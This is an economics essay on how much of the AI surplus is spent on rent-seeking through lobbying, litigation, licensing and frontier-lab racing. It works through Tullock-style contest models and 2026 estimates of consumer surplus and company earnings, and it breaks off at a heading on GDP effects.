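# How much of the AI surplus is spent competing for rents, and what that does to the AI race

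## Surplus, rents and what counts as waste

Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain or keep an income rather than to create new value. A company that hires lobbyists to keep a rival out of its market is rent-seeking, and so is one that goes to court mainly to claim part of what another firm already earns. Economists have studied the practice since the 1960s, mostly in trade policy and regulated industries. Artificial intelligence is a new and very large case. AI systems create value, and the companies that build them, their chip suppliers, the writers and musicians whose work went into the training data, and governments all spend money to influence who gets that value. They pay lobbyists, fund election campaigns, sue each other and argue over licence fees. The total amount spent, and whether it changes the pace of AI development, depends a great deal on what one counts as rent-seeking.

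### Surplus, rent and transfer

The AI surplus is the value that AI creates for users and producers beyond the cost of supplying it. Suppose a programmer would pay up to $60 a month for a coding assistant, pays $20, and costs the supplier $12 to serve. The surplus is $48, of which the programmer keeps $40 and the supplier $8. The Econlib encyclopedia entry *Gordon Tullock* defines the supplier's part as what producers get minus the least they would accept for producing, and gives "economic rent" as another name for it.

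A rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. An engineer who earns $500,000 and would stay for $300,000 collects a rent of $200,000. This is not wasteful in itself. If the employer cuts the salary to $400,000, half of the rent goes to the employer and the engineer keeps doing the same work. Economists call this a transfer, and settlements and licence fees are transfers too. Waste begins when people use working hours, office space or computing power to cause or prevent a transfer.

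Profit from an innovation can look like rent even when most of it repays the investment that made the innovation possible. Suppose a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, spends $1 billion on training a model, and over the model's life takes in $1.3 billion more than the model costs to run. Once the model exists, the lab would keep serving it for far less, so the whole $1.3 billion looks like rent. But the lab would not have trained the model unless it expected to recover the $1 billion plus a normal return for the wait and the risk. If that return is $200 million, the lasting rent is only $100 million. The other $1.2 billion is a quasi-rent, a temporary profit that repays an investment. An estimate that treats all of an AI company's operating profit as rent to compete for will therefore be too high, and the error grows if it leaves out the cost of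 failed models, which the profit from successful ones has to cover.

Following the economist James Buchanan, Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, similarly distinguishes ordinary competitive profit-seeking, which produces new products and moves resources to better uses, from rent-seeking, which only uses resources up. The same firm can do both. According to Boldrin and Levine (2004), in *Rent-Seeking and Innovation*, an innovation is more profitable but less useful to society when others adopt it slowly and the innovator stays a monopolist. So a lab may earn its first profits by inventing something and then turn to rent-seeking, hiring lawyers and lobbyists to make those profits last longer than was needed to make the invention worthwhile.

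### Tullock's argument

Before 1967, economists who measured the harm done by monopoly counted only lost sales. If a monopolist raises its price from $100 to $106 and sales fall from 100 units to 94, the remaining buyers pay $564 more than before. Economists treated that money as a transfer from customers to owners, so they did not count it as a loss to society. The buyers who drop out lose about $18 (half of $6 times six units), which nobody gains. In 1954, the economist Arnold Harberger added up such losses across the United States and got 0.07 percent of national product, an embarrassingly small figure for a profession that had denounced monopoly for decades.

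Gordon Tullock offered a way out in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), suggesting that the $564 attracts spending. He later illustrated the idea in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) with a firm that can drive out every competitor by investing $99 and then collect a monopoly profit of $100. After the firm invests, its accounts show a profit of $1, so a statistician who searches company accounts for monopoly finds next to nothing, although the firm spent $99 of resources to secure the monopoly.

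Theft is in the title because it makes the point without any economics of pricing. A stolen radio still exists, and somebody still listens to it. But the thief spent time and tools on the burglary, and the victim had spent money on locks. Both are social costs, because those resources could have been used for something else. Hillman and Long stress in *Rent Seeking* (2017) that the loss also comes before anyone knows who will succeed, and includes the efforts of would-be thieves who get nothing.

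The *American Economic Review* rejected the article as wrong, and the *Journal of Political Economy* turned it down because its ideas were already well known.

### The first measurements

In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), Krueger named rent-seeking and tried to measure it by studying import licences. When a government limits imports, whoever holds a licence can buy at the world price and sell at the higher domestic price, so businesses compete for licences by travelling to the capital, hiring officials' relatives, or paying bribes. In a sample covering about a tenth of Turkey's imports in 1968, the goods cost 1,443 million lira to land and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After a generous 50 percent allowance for wholesalers' normal costs, the licences were worth about 1,404 million. Scaled up to all imports, this came to about 15 percent of Turkey's national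 product. A rougher calculation for India in 1964 put rents of all kinds at 7.3 percent of national income, most of them from import licences.

These figures measure the value of the rents. Krueger did not count what people spent competing for them, such as on trips to the capital, and wrote that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to find observable measures of how competitive rent-seeking is. The waste equals the rents only if people compete until there is no gain left, and Krueger left readers to judge whether they do.

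*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974) turned the condition into an explicit model with two assumptions. The first is that anyone can compete to become the monopolist, so firms keep spending until another dollar brings only a dollar of expected gain. The second is that the lawyers, lobbyists and other inputs they buy do not rise in price as demand for them rises. Under these assumptions, ten equally placed firms competing for a monopoly worth $1 million will spend $100,000 each. The winner makes a profit of $900,000, but together the firms have spent the full million. Economists call this full dissipation. The dissipation rate is the resources that all contestants spend divided by the value of the prize, so here it is 100 percent.

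With this model Posner could infer the waste from the price increase alone. In studies of American airlines, trucking, oil, milk, eyeglasses and doctors' services, the social cost averaged about 20 percent of the industry's revenue, including the cost of lost sales. If half of the regulated sector resembled those industries, regulation cost the country 1.7 percent of national product, compared with 0.6 percent for monopoly in manufacturing and mining.

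Posner called the estimates crude, and their weakest part is the assumption they depend on most, free entry into the contest. He defended it as standard economics that seemed reasonable until better evidence turned up. He also argued that nobody saw the spending because most of it goes into attempts that fail, such as a lobbying campaign that comes to nothing. This may well be true, but it makes the assumption very hard to refute, since a lack of visible spending is then only weak evidence against it.

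Later evidence has gone against full dissipation. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) recounts that Tullock came to doubt it because the observable spending in the United States looked far too small for the rents at stake. He thought this was because democratic politicians have to hide the favours they grant, and because members of an interest group leave the work to one another. *Rent-seeking drags economic growth* cites a 2003 comparison by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder of $3 billion in campaign money in the 2000 American election cycle with $2 trillion of federal spending. Most federal spending is not a rent, and campaign money is only one way of seeking favours, so the true ratio of rent-seeking spending to rents is higher than these figures imply, but the gap is still very large. *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (del Rosal, 2019) reviews the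 empirical literature and concludes that studies which test the question find dissipation far from complete.

*Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) shows how much the assumption can distort an estimate. The paper valued the rents from a wider set of Indian controls, set the waste equal to the rents, and estimated the waste at 30 to 45 percent of national product. It seems much more likely that the rents were large and that people spent considerably less competing for them.

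### A licence worth 100

For example, suppose two AI firms want an exclusive licence to a publisher's archive, and the licence is worth 100 to whichever gets it. Each spends 20 on lawyers, and the winner pays the publisher 30.

| Party | Gains | Pays | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning firm | 100 | 20 to lawyers, 30 to the publisher | +50 |
| Losing firm | 0 | 20 to lawyers | −20 |
| Publisher | 30 | 0 | +30 |
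| All three | | | +60 |

The archive creates 100 of value and the three parties end up with 60 between them, so 40 is wasted. The 30 that the winner pays the publisher is a transfer. If the publisher had held out for 60, it would have been richer and the winner poorer, but the waste would still be 40. Adding up every payment in the dispute gives 70, which overstates the waste by three quarters. This mistake is easy to make with AI because settlements and licence deals get headlines and legal bills rarely do.

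The lawyers' fees are payments too, but they count as waste rather than transfers because they buy hours of skilled work, which are used up. If the lawyers would have done the same work for 15 instead of 20, then 5 of each fee is a rent to the lawyers and the waste drops from 40 to 30. Posner makes this qualification for inputs whose supply is limited. It could matter where a few specialists can set their own fees.

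The dissipation rate in the example is 40 percent if the prize is the licence's value, and 57 percent if the prize is the 70 that the winner has left after paying the publisher. Either definition is defensible, but anyone making an estimate has to use the same one throughout.

Transfers can also lead people to spend resources competing for them. Tollison classes a bribe as a transfer because it uses up no resources, but Krueger and Posner argue that lucrative bribes draw people into competing for the posts that receive them. Similarly, a large settlement may bring new claimants to court. Their legal costs should then be counted, but the settlement still should not. Posner preferred to auction television licences, so that the public would receive money that applicants would otherwise spend on hearings. If the publisher sold the archive to the highest bidder, most of the 40 could disappear.

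### When the spending is useful

Some of this spending is useful. Legislators writing rules for AI often know less about it than the companies do, and lobbyists give them information, even if it is partial. A lawsuit over training data can settle the law for hundreds of firms that weren't part of the case and compensate an author whose rights a company infringed. Licence fees give people a reason to keep writing and recording.

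Economists have made similar replies. Tollison objects to studies that count locks as waste, since where there are burglars, a lock protects property and makes it more productive. Posner treats patent law partly as a saving, because without it inventors would spend heavily on keeping secrets. *Tariff Seeking and the Efficient Tariff* goes furthest, working out the conditions under which lobbying is socially desirable in an economy that policy has already distorted, where the resources spent on lobbying might otherwise have done harm in the wrong industry.

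Tollison counts a lock or a lawyer as wasteful only if the resources could feasibly move to a more productive use. The principle is sound, but Tollison also argues that the resulting figure is probably low, because lobbyists and lawyers would resist the move. This means that the harder waste is to remove, the less of it is counted, which is odd. It seems better to record all the resources used up and state separately how much of them served a useful purpose.

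The useful part is probably smaller than the reply implies. A court will often reach the same ruling whether two opposing firms spend 10 each on lawyers or 20 each. The ruling has value, but the additional 20 in combined spending adds little to it, and each firm spends its extra 10 because the other does.

### The contestants, and two ways of counting

Four groups do most of the spending to compete for rents in AI. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind want rules they can work under, preferably ones that burden their rivals more, and they also fight copyright claims. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, need government permission to sell their most advanced products in some countries, much like Krueger's importers. Rights holders, including newspapers, book publishers, record companies and individual authors, want to be paid for the use of their work or to be able to refuse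 that use. Governments decide many of the contests by writing rules and awarding contracts, but they also compete with one another for AI companies and the taxes those companies pay. Users have a large stake in the outcome but take little part, because no single subscriber gains enough to justify hiring a lobbyist.

The narrow measure of what these groups spend includes only the resources they use up in lobbying, elections, litigation and licensing disputes. The broad measure also includes some of the spending on the race, the competition among frontier labs to reach more capable AI first. It counts race spending that changes who wins without adding to what AI can do for anyone.

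The case for a broad measure is that rent-seeking does not always look like lobbying. Krueger describes governments that allotted import licences in proportion to factory capacity. To get more licences, firms invested in capacity they did not need. Posner describes airlines that could not compete on price under regulation and spent their profits on better service, which was worth something to passengers but less than it cost. Some spending on AI research and computing may be similar, but estimating how much requires a judgement about what would have happened without the rivalry.

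Earlier estimates of the total cost of rent-seeking depend on what each study counts as waste. Hillman and Ursprung note that Cowling and Mueller obtained high costs for the United States and Britain in 1978 by defining advertising as rent-seeking, and that another economist responded by defending markets. In Tollison's survey, estimates for the United States run from about 3 percent of national product to almost half, and the highest comes from a study that counted locks, insurance, police and the military.

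The same problem is larger for AI, because frontier labs spend far more on computing than on lawyers and lobbyists. As an illustration, suppose the narrow measure is 5 and race spending is 500. If the share of race spending that only changes who wins is a tenth, the broad measure is 55. If the share is a fifth, the broad measure is 105, even though lobbying and lawsuits are unchanged. An error of one percentage point in the share changes the broad measure by 5, as much as the entire narrow measure.

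## Choosing a contest model and predicting what will be spent

Companies disclose only part of what they spend on lobbyists, lawyers and rivalry, so anyone estimating either measure has to predict the rest. Economists do this with models of contests, which are competitions in which every party pays for its effort whether or not it wins. A model needs the value of the prize, the number of contestants, the differences between them, and a contest success function, which is the formula that turns efforts into chances of winning or shares of the prize. For two equal rivals and a prize of 100, the models below predict total spending anywhere from nothing to 100, depending on the formula.

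### The lottery contest

Posner assumed that contestants spend the whole prize, while Tullock's 1980 model calculates how much they spend. In its simplest form, the model resembles a raffle, in which a firm that buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30 percent chance of winning. More generally, a contestant's chance is its effort raised to the power r, divided by the sum of everyone's efforts, each raised to the power r. The exponent r, called the contest's decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. Against a single rival, doubling one's effort doubles the odds of winning if r is 1, quadruples them if r is 2, and multiplies them by only about 1.4 if r is 0.5.

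Suppose n equal contestants compete for a prize worth V. One of them spends x while each of the others spends y. Its expected gain is

V · xʳ / (xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ) − x

It should keep spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

V · r(n − 1)xʳ⁻¹yʳ / (xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ)² = 1

All the contestants face the same problem, so in a symmetric solution y equals x, and the left side shrinks to rV(n − 1)/(n²x). Therefore

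each contestant spends rV(n − 1)/n², and together they spend rV(n − 1)/n

Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives the same result as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no contestant could gain by changing only its own spending. At r = 1, two contestants each spend a quarter of the prize, for a total of half. Three each spend two ninths, for a total of two thirds. Total spending is less than the prize because a contestant's new tickets also reduce the value of the tickets it already holds.

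V is how much more winning is worth than losing, after any payment the winner has to make. In the earlier example of the publisher's archive, the licence was worth 100 and the winner paid 30 for it, so the firms were competing for 70. Each spent 20 on lawyers, which fits the formula if r is about 1.14.

The solution holds only if the contestants would rather take part than stay out. Each expects to gain V(n − r(n − 1))/n², which is negative when r exceeds n/(n − 1). That limit is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. If two firms compete for 100 and r is 3, each would spend 75 under the formula for an even chance of winning 100. Each would expect to lose 25 and would do better to spend nothing. But if one firm spends nothing, the other can cut its own spending to almost nothing, and the first would then gain by competing again. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game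 when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that the two firms then choose their spending at random, and that their expected total spending does not exceed the prize in any equilibrium, because either can always stay out.

### When the largest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, which is the limit of Tullock's formula as r grows without bound, the rival that spends the most is certain to win. Here too, equal rivals cannot settle on fixed amounts. If one spends 40 on a prize of 100, the other can spend 41 and win. In equilibrium, each of two rivals picks an amount between 0 and 100 at random, with every amount equally likely. A firm that spends 60 wins 60 percent of the time, so its average winnings equal its costs, and the same is true of any other amount in that range. Each rival spends 50 on average, so their average total equals the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries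 (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, prove that the average total is the same for any number of equal rivals, although with three or more there are infinitely many equilibria, including some in which only two rivals ever spend anything.

Total spending varies widely around the average. With two rivals, it exceeds the prize in half of all such contests. So a single lawsuit that cost more than it was worth is consistent with a model in which nobody expects to overspend, though a long run of such lawsuits would not be.

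The table gives total spending by equal contestants as a percentage of the prize.

| Contestants | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | Largest effort always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

With five or ten contestants, an r of 1.5 is above the limit, so the figures come from the equilibrium in which everyone randomises in the same way. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), no contestant expects to gain anything in this equilibrium. The r = 0.5 column never exceeds 50, but this depends on the first dollar of effort being extremely productive. Cornes and Hartley (2001) show that if returns diminish but the first dollar has only a limited effect, total spending approaches the full prize as the number of contestants grows, even if the contestants differ.

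### Unequal contestants

Suppose the prize is worth 10 to one firm and 2 to the other. In the lottery contest with r = 1, each firm again spends until another dollar brings in a dollar, so the firms spend in proportion to their values. The stronger firm spends 1.39 and the weaker 0.28, or 1.67 in total. In the all-pay auction, the weaker firm will never spend more than 2, so the stronger never needs to either. The stronger firm picks an amount at random between 0 and 2 and spends 1 on average. The weaker stays out 80 percent of the time and spends 0.2 on average, which makes the total 1.2.

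If the prize had been worth 6 to each firm, total spending would have been 3 in the lottery contest and 6 in the all-pay auction. Inequality lowers spending in both, because the weaker firm is unlikely to win and the stronger firm faces little threat, but the drop is much larger in the all-pay auction, where the largest effort always wins. Once the prize is worth more than about 2.4 times as much to one firm as to the other, total spending is lower in the all-pay auction than in the lottery contest. Someone who knows that a contest is very decisive, but not whether the rivals are closely matched, therefore cannot predict whether spending will be high or low.

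The dissipation rate for unequal rivals also depends on whose value of the prize is in the denominator. Total spending of 1.67 is 17 percent of what the prize is worth to the stronger firm and 83 percent of what it is worth to the weaker one, so an estimate means little unless the estimator says which value they used.

Firms can also differ in their starting position. Suppose two parties have the same amount at stake, but one would win 90 percent of the time at equal effort, perhaps because the law favours it. In Corchón's version of the lottery contest, each party spends the prize multiplied by both parties' chances of winning. For a prize of 100, that is 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9 each. If the contest were even, each would spend 25. Because both spend the same amount, the favourite still wins 90 percent of the time.

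Weak contestants often stay out. If two firms value a prize at 10, a third will join the lottery contest only if it values the prize at more than 5, and it will stay out of the all-pay auction if it values the prize at less than 10. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, use this to explain why few parties take an active part in political contests and why they spend little compared with the prize. So setting n to the number of parties with an interest in an AI bill will usually predict far too much spending.

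### Contests in several rounds

A contest can run for several rounds, as when a lawsuit goes to appeal or a bill returns in the next session. Suppose two equal parties compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two rounds, and each round is a lottery contest at r = 1. Working backwards from the last round, they spend a combined 33 in the first round, 19 in the second, and 50 in the third if there is one. A third round takes place only a quarter of the time, so the expected total is 64, compared with 50 for a single-round contest. Spending falls in the second round because the party that lost the first has less to gain and spends less, which lets its opponent spend less too.

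This discouragement keeps total spending below the prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves, for a broad class of such contests, that the parties together spend less than the prize on average if the contest can end after a finite number of rounds. The upper limit on average spending rises towards the full prize as the minimum number of rounds increases.

Spending also depends on whether contestants move one after another and can see what earlier ones spent. For two equal contestants, the order makes no difference. With three, total spending rises from 67 percent of the prize when they move at the same time to 79 percent when they move in sequence, because those who move early spend more to discourage those who come later. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that even a few contestants moving in sequence spend almost as much as the prize is worth.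 Lobbying could work like this where firms have to publish their spending every quarter.

### Entry, budgets and risk

If anyone can join a contest, the number of contestants depends on what they could earn elsewhere. In Corchón's model of entry, suppose the prize is 100, r is 1, and each potential contestant could earn 1 from productive work. People join until the expected gain from competing falls to 1, which happens at ten contestants. Together they spend 90 and give up 10 in productive earnings, so the full cost is 100. Posner's conclusion therefore holds even though each contestant expects to gain, as long as the cost includes what they could have produced instead.

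When r lies between 1 and 2, entry can reduce the expected gain to zero. This happens with five contestants if r is 1.25 and with three if r is 1.5. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* points out that the zero-profit argument makes sense only in this range. When r is 1 or less, a contestant expects some gain however many others join.

Most AI contests don't seem to have free entry. Only someone who owns a copyright can sue over it, and training a frontier model takes more money than most companies can raise, though lobbying is easier to join.

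When one side has a tight budget, both sides spend less. In a lottery contest over 100 at r = 1, two equal rivals would spend 25 each. If one of them, say a small publisher suing a frontier lab, can afford only 4, the lab's best reply is to spend 16. Total spending falls from 50 to 20, and the publisher's chance of winning falls from a half to a fifth. In an all-pay auction, the lab could win for certain by spending slightly more than 4. Low spending in such a case doesn't show that the prize was small.

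Risk aversion can raise or lower spending, because spending more makes a contestant less likely to lose but increases its loss if it does. Cornes and Hartley (2008) prove that an equilibrium exists when contestants in Tullock's model are risk averse, but give an example in which identical contestants can spend either equal or different amounts in equilibrium. Limited liability further complicates the prediction, because a start-up that will go bankrupt if it loses has little reason to care how much it would then owe.

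### Effort that enlarges the prize

Everything so far treats effort as useful only for winning. That is a reasonable approximation for a second team of lawyers but not for research, which may win a race and also produce something valuable.

Corchón lets each unit of effort add a fixed amount to the prize. Suppose two labs compete for 100 in a lottery contest at r = 1, and every dollar they spend adds 50 cents to the prize. Each dollar then costs a lab 50 cents net, so each lab spends 50 instead of 25. Total spending doubles to 100, and the prize grows to 150. The labs spend 100 to create 50, so the net loss is 50, the same as when effort adds nothing to the prize.

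This result matters for the broad measure because productive effort raises spending on a race without making it more wasteful, so gross research spending is a bad guide to waste. If users also gain more than the labs can charge them, the net loss is even smaller and may become a net benefit.

### When a lead in time decides

Tullock's formula depends on the ratio of efforts. Spending 10 against 20 gives the same odds as spending 1,000 against 2,000, and a party that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent that spends a cent. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that in real conflicts one side sometimes gives up and keeps something, and sometimes neither side fights. Hirshleifer proposed a formula based on the difference between efforts, now usually called the logit form. With two contestants who spend x₁ and x₂, the first one's chance is

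exp(kx₁) / (exp(kx₁) + exp(kx₂))

where k measures decisiveness. Suppose k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to both. If neither spends anything, each has an even chance, and a first dollar would raise that chance by one percentage point, which is worth exactly a dollar. Neither gains by starting, so peace is an equilibrium. In Tullock's model it never is, because the first cent would raise a contestant's chance from 50 to 100 percent.

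In the logit form, if the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing but still has a 6.7 percent chance of winning. Under Tullock's formula at r = 1, they would spend 64 and 16. Ewerhart and Sun find in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that when several unequal contestants compete under the logit form, at most one spends anything unless the outcome depends very closely on effort.

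When effort is measured in money, the logit form's k is a per-dollar value. A k fitted to one dispute therefore cannot simply be used for another with budgets ten times as large, and even inflation changes it.

This is much less of a problem when the contestants compete over dates. Suppose one lab will release a model in 12 months and another in 24. The ratio of those times is two to one, but counting from a year earlier would make it three to two without changing anything about the race. The gap is 12 months either way. So the difference form is the better choice where customers or investors reward whoever arrives earlier.

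*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) applies it to frontier labs. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by a constant factor. In the main calibration, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third. If three labs are tied, gaining a one-month lead raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. A lab would therefore pay up to 1.7 percent of the prize for that month, but if all three labs pay for it, their chances stay the same.

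Gan chose this decisiveness, rather than estimating it from market data, so that the labs in the model would put half of their computing power into research. The result is very sensitive to that choice. Halving the decisiveness cuts the research share to 8 percent, and doubling it raises the share to the model's 95 percent ceiling. The number of labs matters almost as much, since two labs would put 11 percent of their computing power into research and four would hit the ceiling. Without independent evidence on how much a lead is worth, a model of this kind can be made to fit nearly any level of race spending.

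*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines the logit form with a prize that grows as a firm's own technology improves. When two firms are level, the incentive to keep going is the growth rate of the prize plus half the contest's decisiveness. The first term would exist without rivalry, while the second comes from taking a rival's share.

In some product races, quality matters more than release dates. *Search Contests* (2026) models rivals who pay for one attempt after another until each has a result it considers good enough, and the best result wins. Suppose four labs compete for $100 million and each attempt costs $1 million. Each lab holds out for a result in the top 4 percent, which takes 25 attempts and $25 million on average, so together they spend the entire value of the prize. The range of possible quality doesn't affect these figures, but it does affect how much of the spending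 is wasted, because users benefit from a better winning product.

### A race for general AI with few entrants

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri built an all-pay model of a race to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of problems. It is all-pay in the sense that losers do not get their investment back, but the largest investment does not win for certain. A team's chance of success is

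a · (own investment) / (b + everyone's investment)

where a is the highest chance its technology could ever give it and b reflects how hard the problem is. Because of b, a team may fail even if nobody competes with it. Teams maximise their chance of winning, as long as they don't expect to lose money.

Each team can therefore work out its limit, the total investment in the race above which it would lose money. If the prize is 1 and investment costs 1 per unit, this limit is a − b. Suppose b is 0.1 for both teams, while a is 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for its rival. The leader's limit is then 0.7 and the rival's is 0.5. The leader invests 0.7, and the rival stays out because at that level any investment it made would lose money. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part and that their number is unlikely ever to be very large.

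The result depends heavily on what the teams want. If the leader maximises profit instead, it invests less, and its rival can compete. With the same numbers, the leader invests 0.15 and the rival, still trying to maximise its chance of winning, invests 0.35. Total investment falls from 0.7 to 0.5, even though two teams are now investing instead of one. So a small number of competitors doesn't mean that little is being spent.

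Read strictly, the model wrongly predicts that only one team will stay in the race unless several are exactly tied. Gan reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed a White House accord on advanced AI in September 2026, and all five were developing large models. They probably stayed in the race because labs behind the leader still sell their models to paying customers. Naudé and Dimitri show that a prize for partial success makes teams invest more. The model's broader conclusion, that high costs keep the field small, has held up better than the winner-takes-all assumption behind it.

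### Spending in laboratory contests

Researchers can test these predictions by having volunteers compete for real money. In an experiment that Baye and colleagues discuss, Millner and Pratt had pairs compete for $8. At r = 1 a pair should in theory spend half the prize, but the pairs spent 56 percent on average. Millner and Pratt later found that attitudes to risk could explain the difference.

At r = 3 the pairs spent 84 percent of the prize. In the true equilibrium the contestants randomise and spend close to 100 percent, and Baye and colleagues consider the results consistent with it. Millner and Pratt had compared the results with a prediction of 150 percent, which made spending look far too low, but that prediction came from using Tullock's formula above its limit of r = 2. So the experiment found a modest excess at r = 1 and none at r = 3, which is a weak basis for adding a standard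 markup to every prediction.

Overconfidence is one reason actual spending might exceed the equilibrium. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, show that it lowers spending when there are two equally able contestants, but can raise it when there are more, sometimes above the value of the prize. It also draws in more contestants. The 2025 version of the paper describes overconfident contestants as overestimating the effect of their own effort by some factor. If five firms competing for 100 at r = 1 each believe that their effort counts double, each spends about 22 and the total is 111, compared with 80 if they were realistic. An overconfident firm feels safe enough to spend less when it has a single rival, but when it has many, it overestimates the return on each extra dollar and spends more. Overconfidence therefore seems a more serious concern for a race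 among several labs than for a lawsuit between two companies.

### Matching disputes to models

| Dispute | Model to start from | Most important inputs | Signs of a bad match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Lottery contest with a favourite, in rounds if an appeal is likely | What each side gains by winning; its chance at equal effort | One side is almost certain to win, or cannot afford its predicted spending |
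| Legislation | Lottery contest between groups | The stake of each group's largest members | The estimate treats a divided industry as one contestant |
| Exclusive licence | All-pay auction if officials score applications by a fixed rule; lottery contest if they have discretion | The licence's value to the two strongest applicants | Several applicants can get a licence, or losers pay nothing |
| Product race | Logit contest over dates, or a search contest if quality decides | The value of a month's lead; the number of close rivals | Latecomers earn nearly as much as the leader |

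In a contest over legislation, the two sides' efforts can determine how far the final text leans towards each of them, rather than who wins outright. A group's effective stake may be less than the sum of its members' stakes, because members tend to leave the work to one another. In Corchón's model, if a rule is worth 20 to each of five firms and they contribute voluntarily, the group spends as much in total as a single firm with 20 at stake. A trade association that can make its members pay may spend as though it had 100 at stake. Observed political spending is still far below most predictions.

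The lawsuit model assumes that each side pays its own lawyers, so it needs changing where the loser pays both sides' lawyers. For product races, some patent-race models give the same formulas as Tullock's contest, so the choice between them may matter less than the value of r.

Anyone who knows what the parties spent in a similar dispute can work backwards to r. For two equal contestants, r is twice their total spending divided by the prize. If two firms spent 150 on a case supposedly worth 100, r would be 3, which is above the limit, so the formula cannot be right here. Most likely the prize was larger than it seemed, for example because the ruling would also decide later claims. If they spent only 1, r would be 0.02, meaning that doubling its effort would improve a firm's odds by just over 1 percent. More plausibly, one side was much weaker, short of money or relying on others to pay.

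## Measuring the surplus and the prizes at stake

Spending on rent-seeking can be measured as a share of the AI surplus or as a share of the prize in a particular contest. The second measure is the dissipation rate, which is what contest models predict. The prize is usually far smaller than the surplus, because a single law or lawsuit affects only part of the industry's profit.

Nobody measures the whole AI surplus directly. The usual substitutes are surveys of users, company accounts, the effect on GDP and stock market values.

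### What users gain

The best evidence on how much users value AI comes from asking how much money they would accept to go without it. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American users for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The shares who refused each amount form a demand curve, and the area under it, up to $500, gives an average value of $124.50 per user per month. With 115 million users, this comes to $172 billion a year.

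The researchers don't subtract subscription fees. Someone who gives up AI also stops paying for it, so the sum they would accept to give it up is already net of the price.

Estimates of the consumer surplus from AI have risen quickly. Collis and Brynjolfsson put it at $97 billion for 2024 in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). It was $116 billion in July 2025, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the latest growth came from new users.

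A minority of users accounts for nearly all of the total. In March the median value was only about $11 a month, so the half of users who valued AI least together held under 5 percent of the surplus. The estimate is least reliable for the people who value AI most, because the calculation assigns $500 to the 12 percent of respondents who refused even that amount. If each of them actually valued AI at $1,000 a month, the total would be $255 billion instead of $172 billion.

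Nobody in the survey received money or lost access, and people may answer differently when the offer is real. The total also covers only Americans aged 18 to 64 and excludes most of what businesses gain, although nearly half of the respondents used AI for work and may have counted some of those gains.

In the survey, users also put a value on losing every AI tool at once. A user who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of different tools valued AI. So $183 billion is a poor guide to what any one lab could charge.

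### What companies earn

In autumn 2026, most of the visible profit was in chips. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). The frontier labs that depend on those chips took in much less. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on quarterly revenue of $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Nvidia's profit was 2.4 times the two labs' combined revenue.

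The two labs' figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's loss includes $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, it made a profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15 percent. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which has little to do with selling AI. Dina points out that the labs even count revenue differently, since Anthropic includes what its cloud partners sell for it, while OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales.

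The cloud companies sit between Nvidia and the labs. They bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter, just over half of its revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. Their profit from AI is hard to determine because they sell it alongside storage, office software and advertising. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms are investing so much that they risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Less is known about the companies that build applications on the labs' models, since most are private and don't publish their accounts.

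Part of Nvidia's profit comes from investors who are covering the labs' losses in the hope of later profits, so the profit is not simply Nvidia's share of what AI is worth today. If a lab loses $1 billion and that money becomes profit for its chip supplier, this is a transfer from the lab's investors to the supplier. An estimate of the producers' part of the surplus has to add up the profits along the whole chain and subtract the losses. It should also allow for timing, because Nvidia records its profit when it sells a chip, while the buyer may use the chip for years.

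### The effect on GDP

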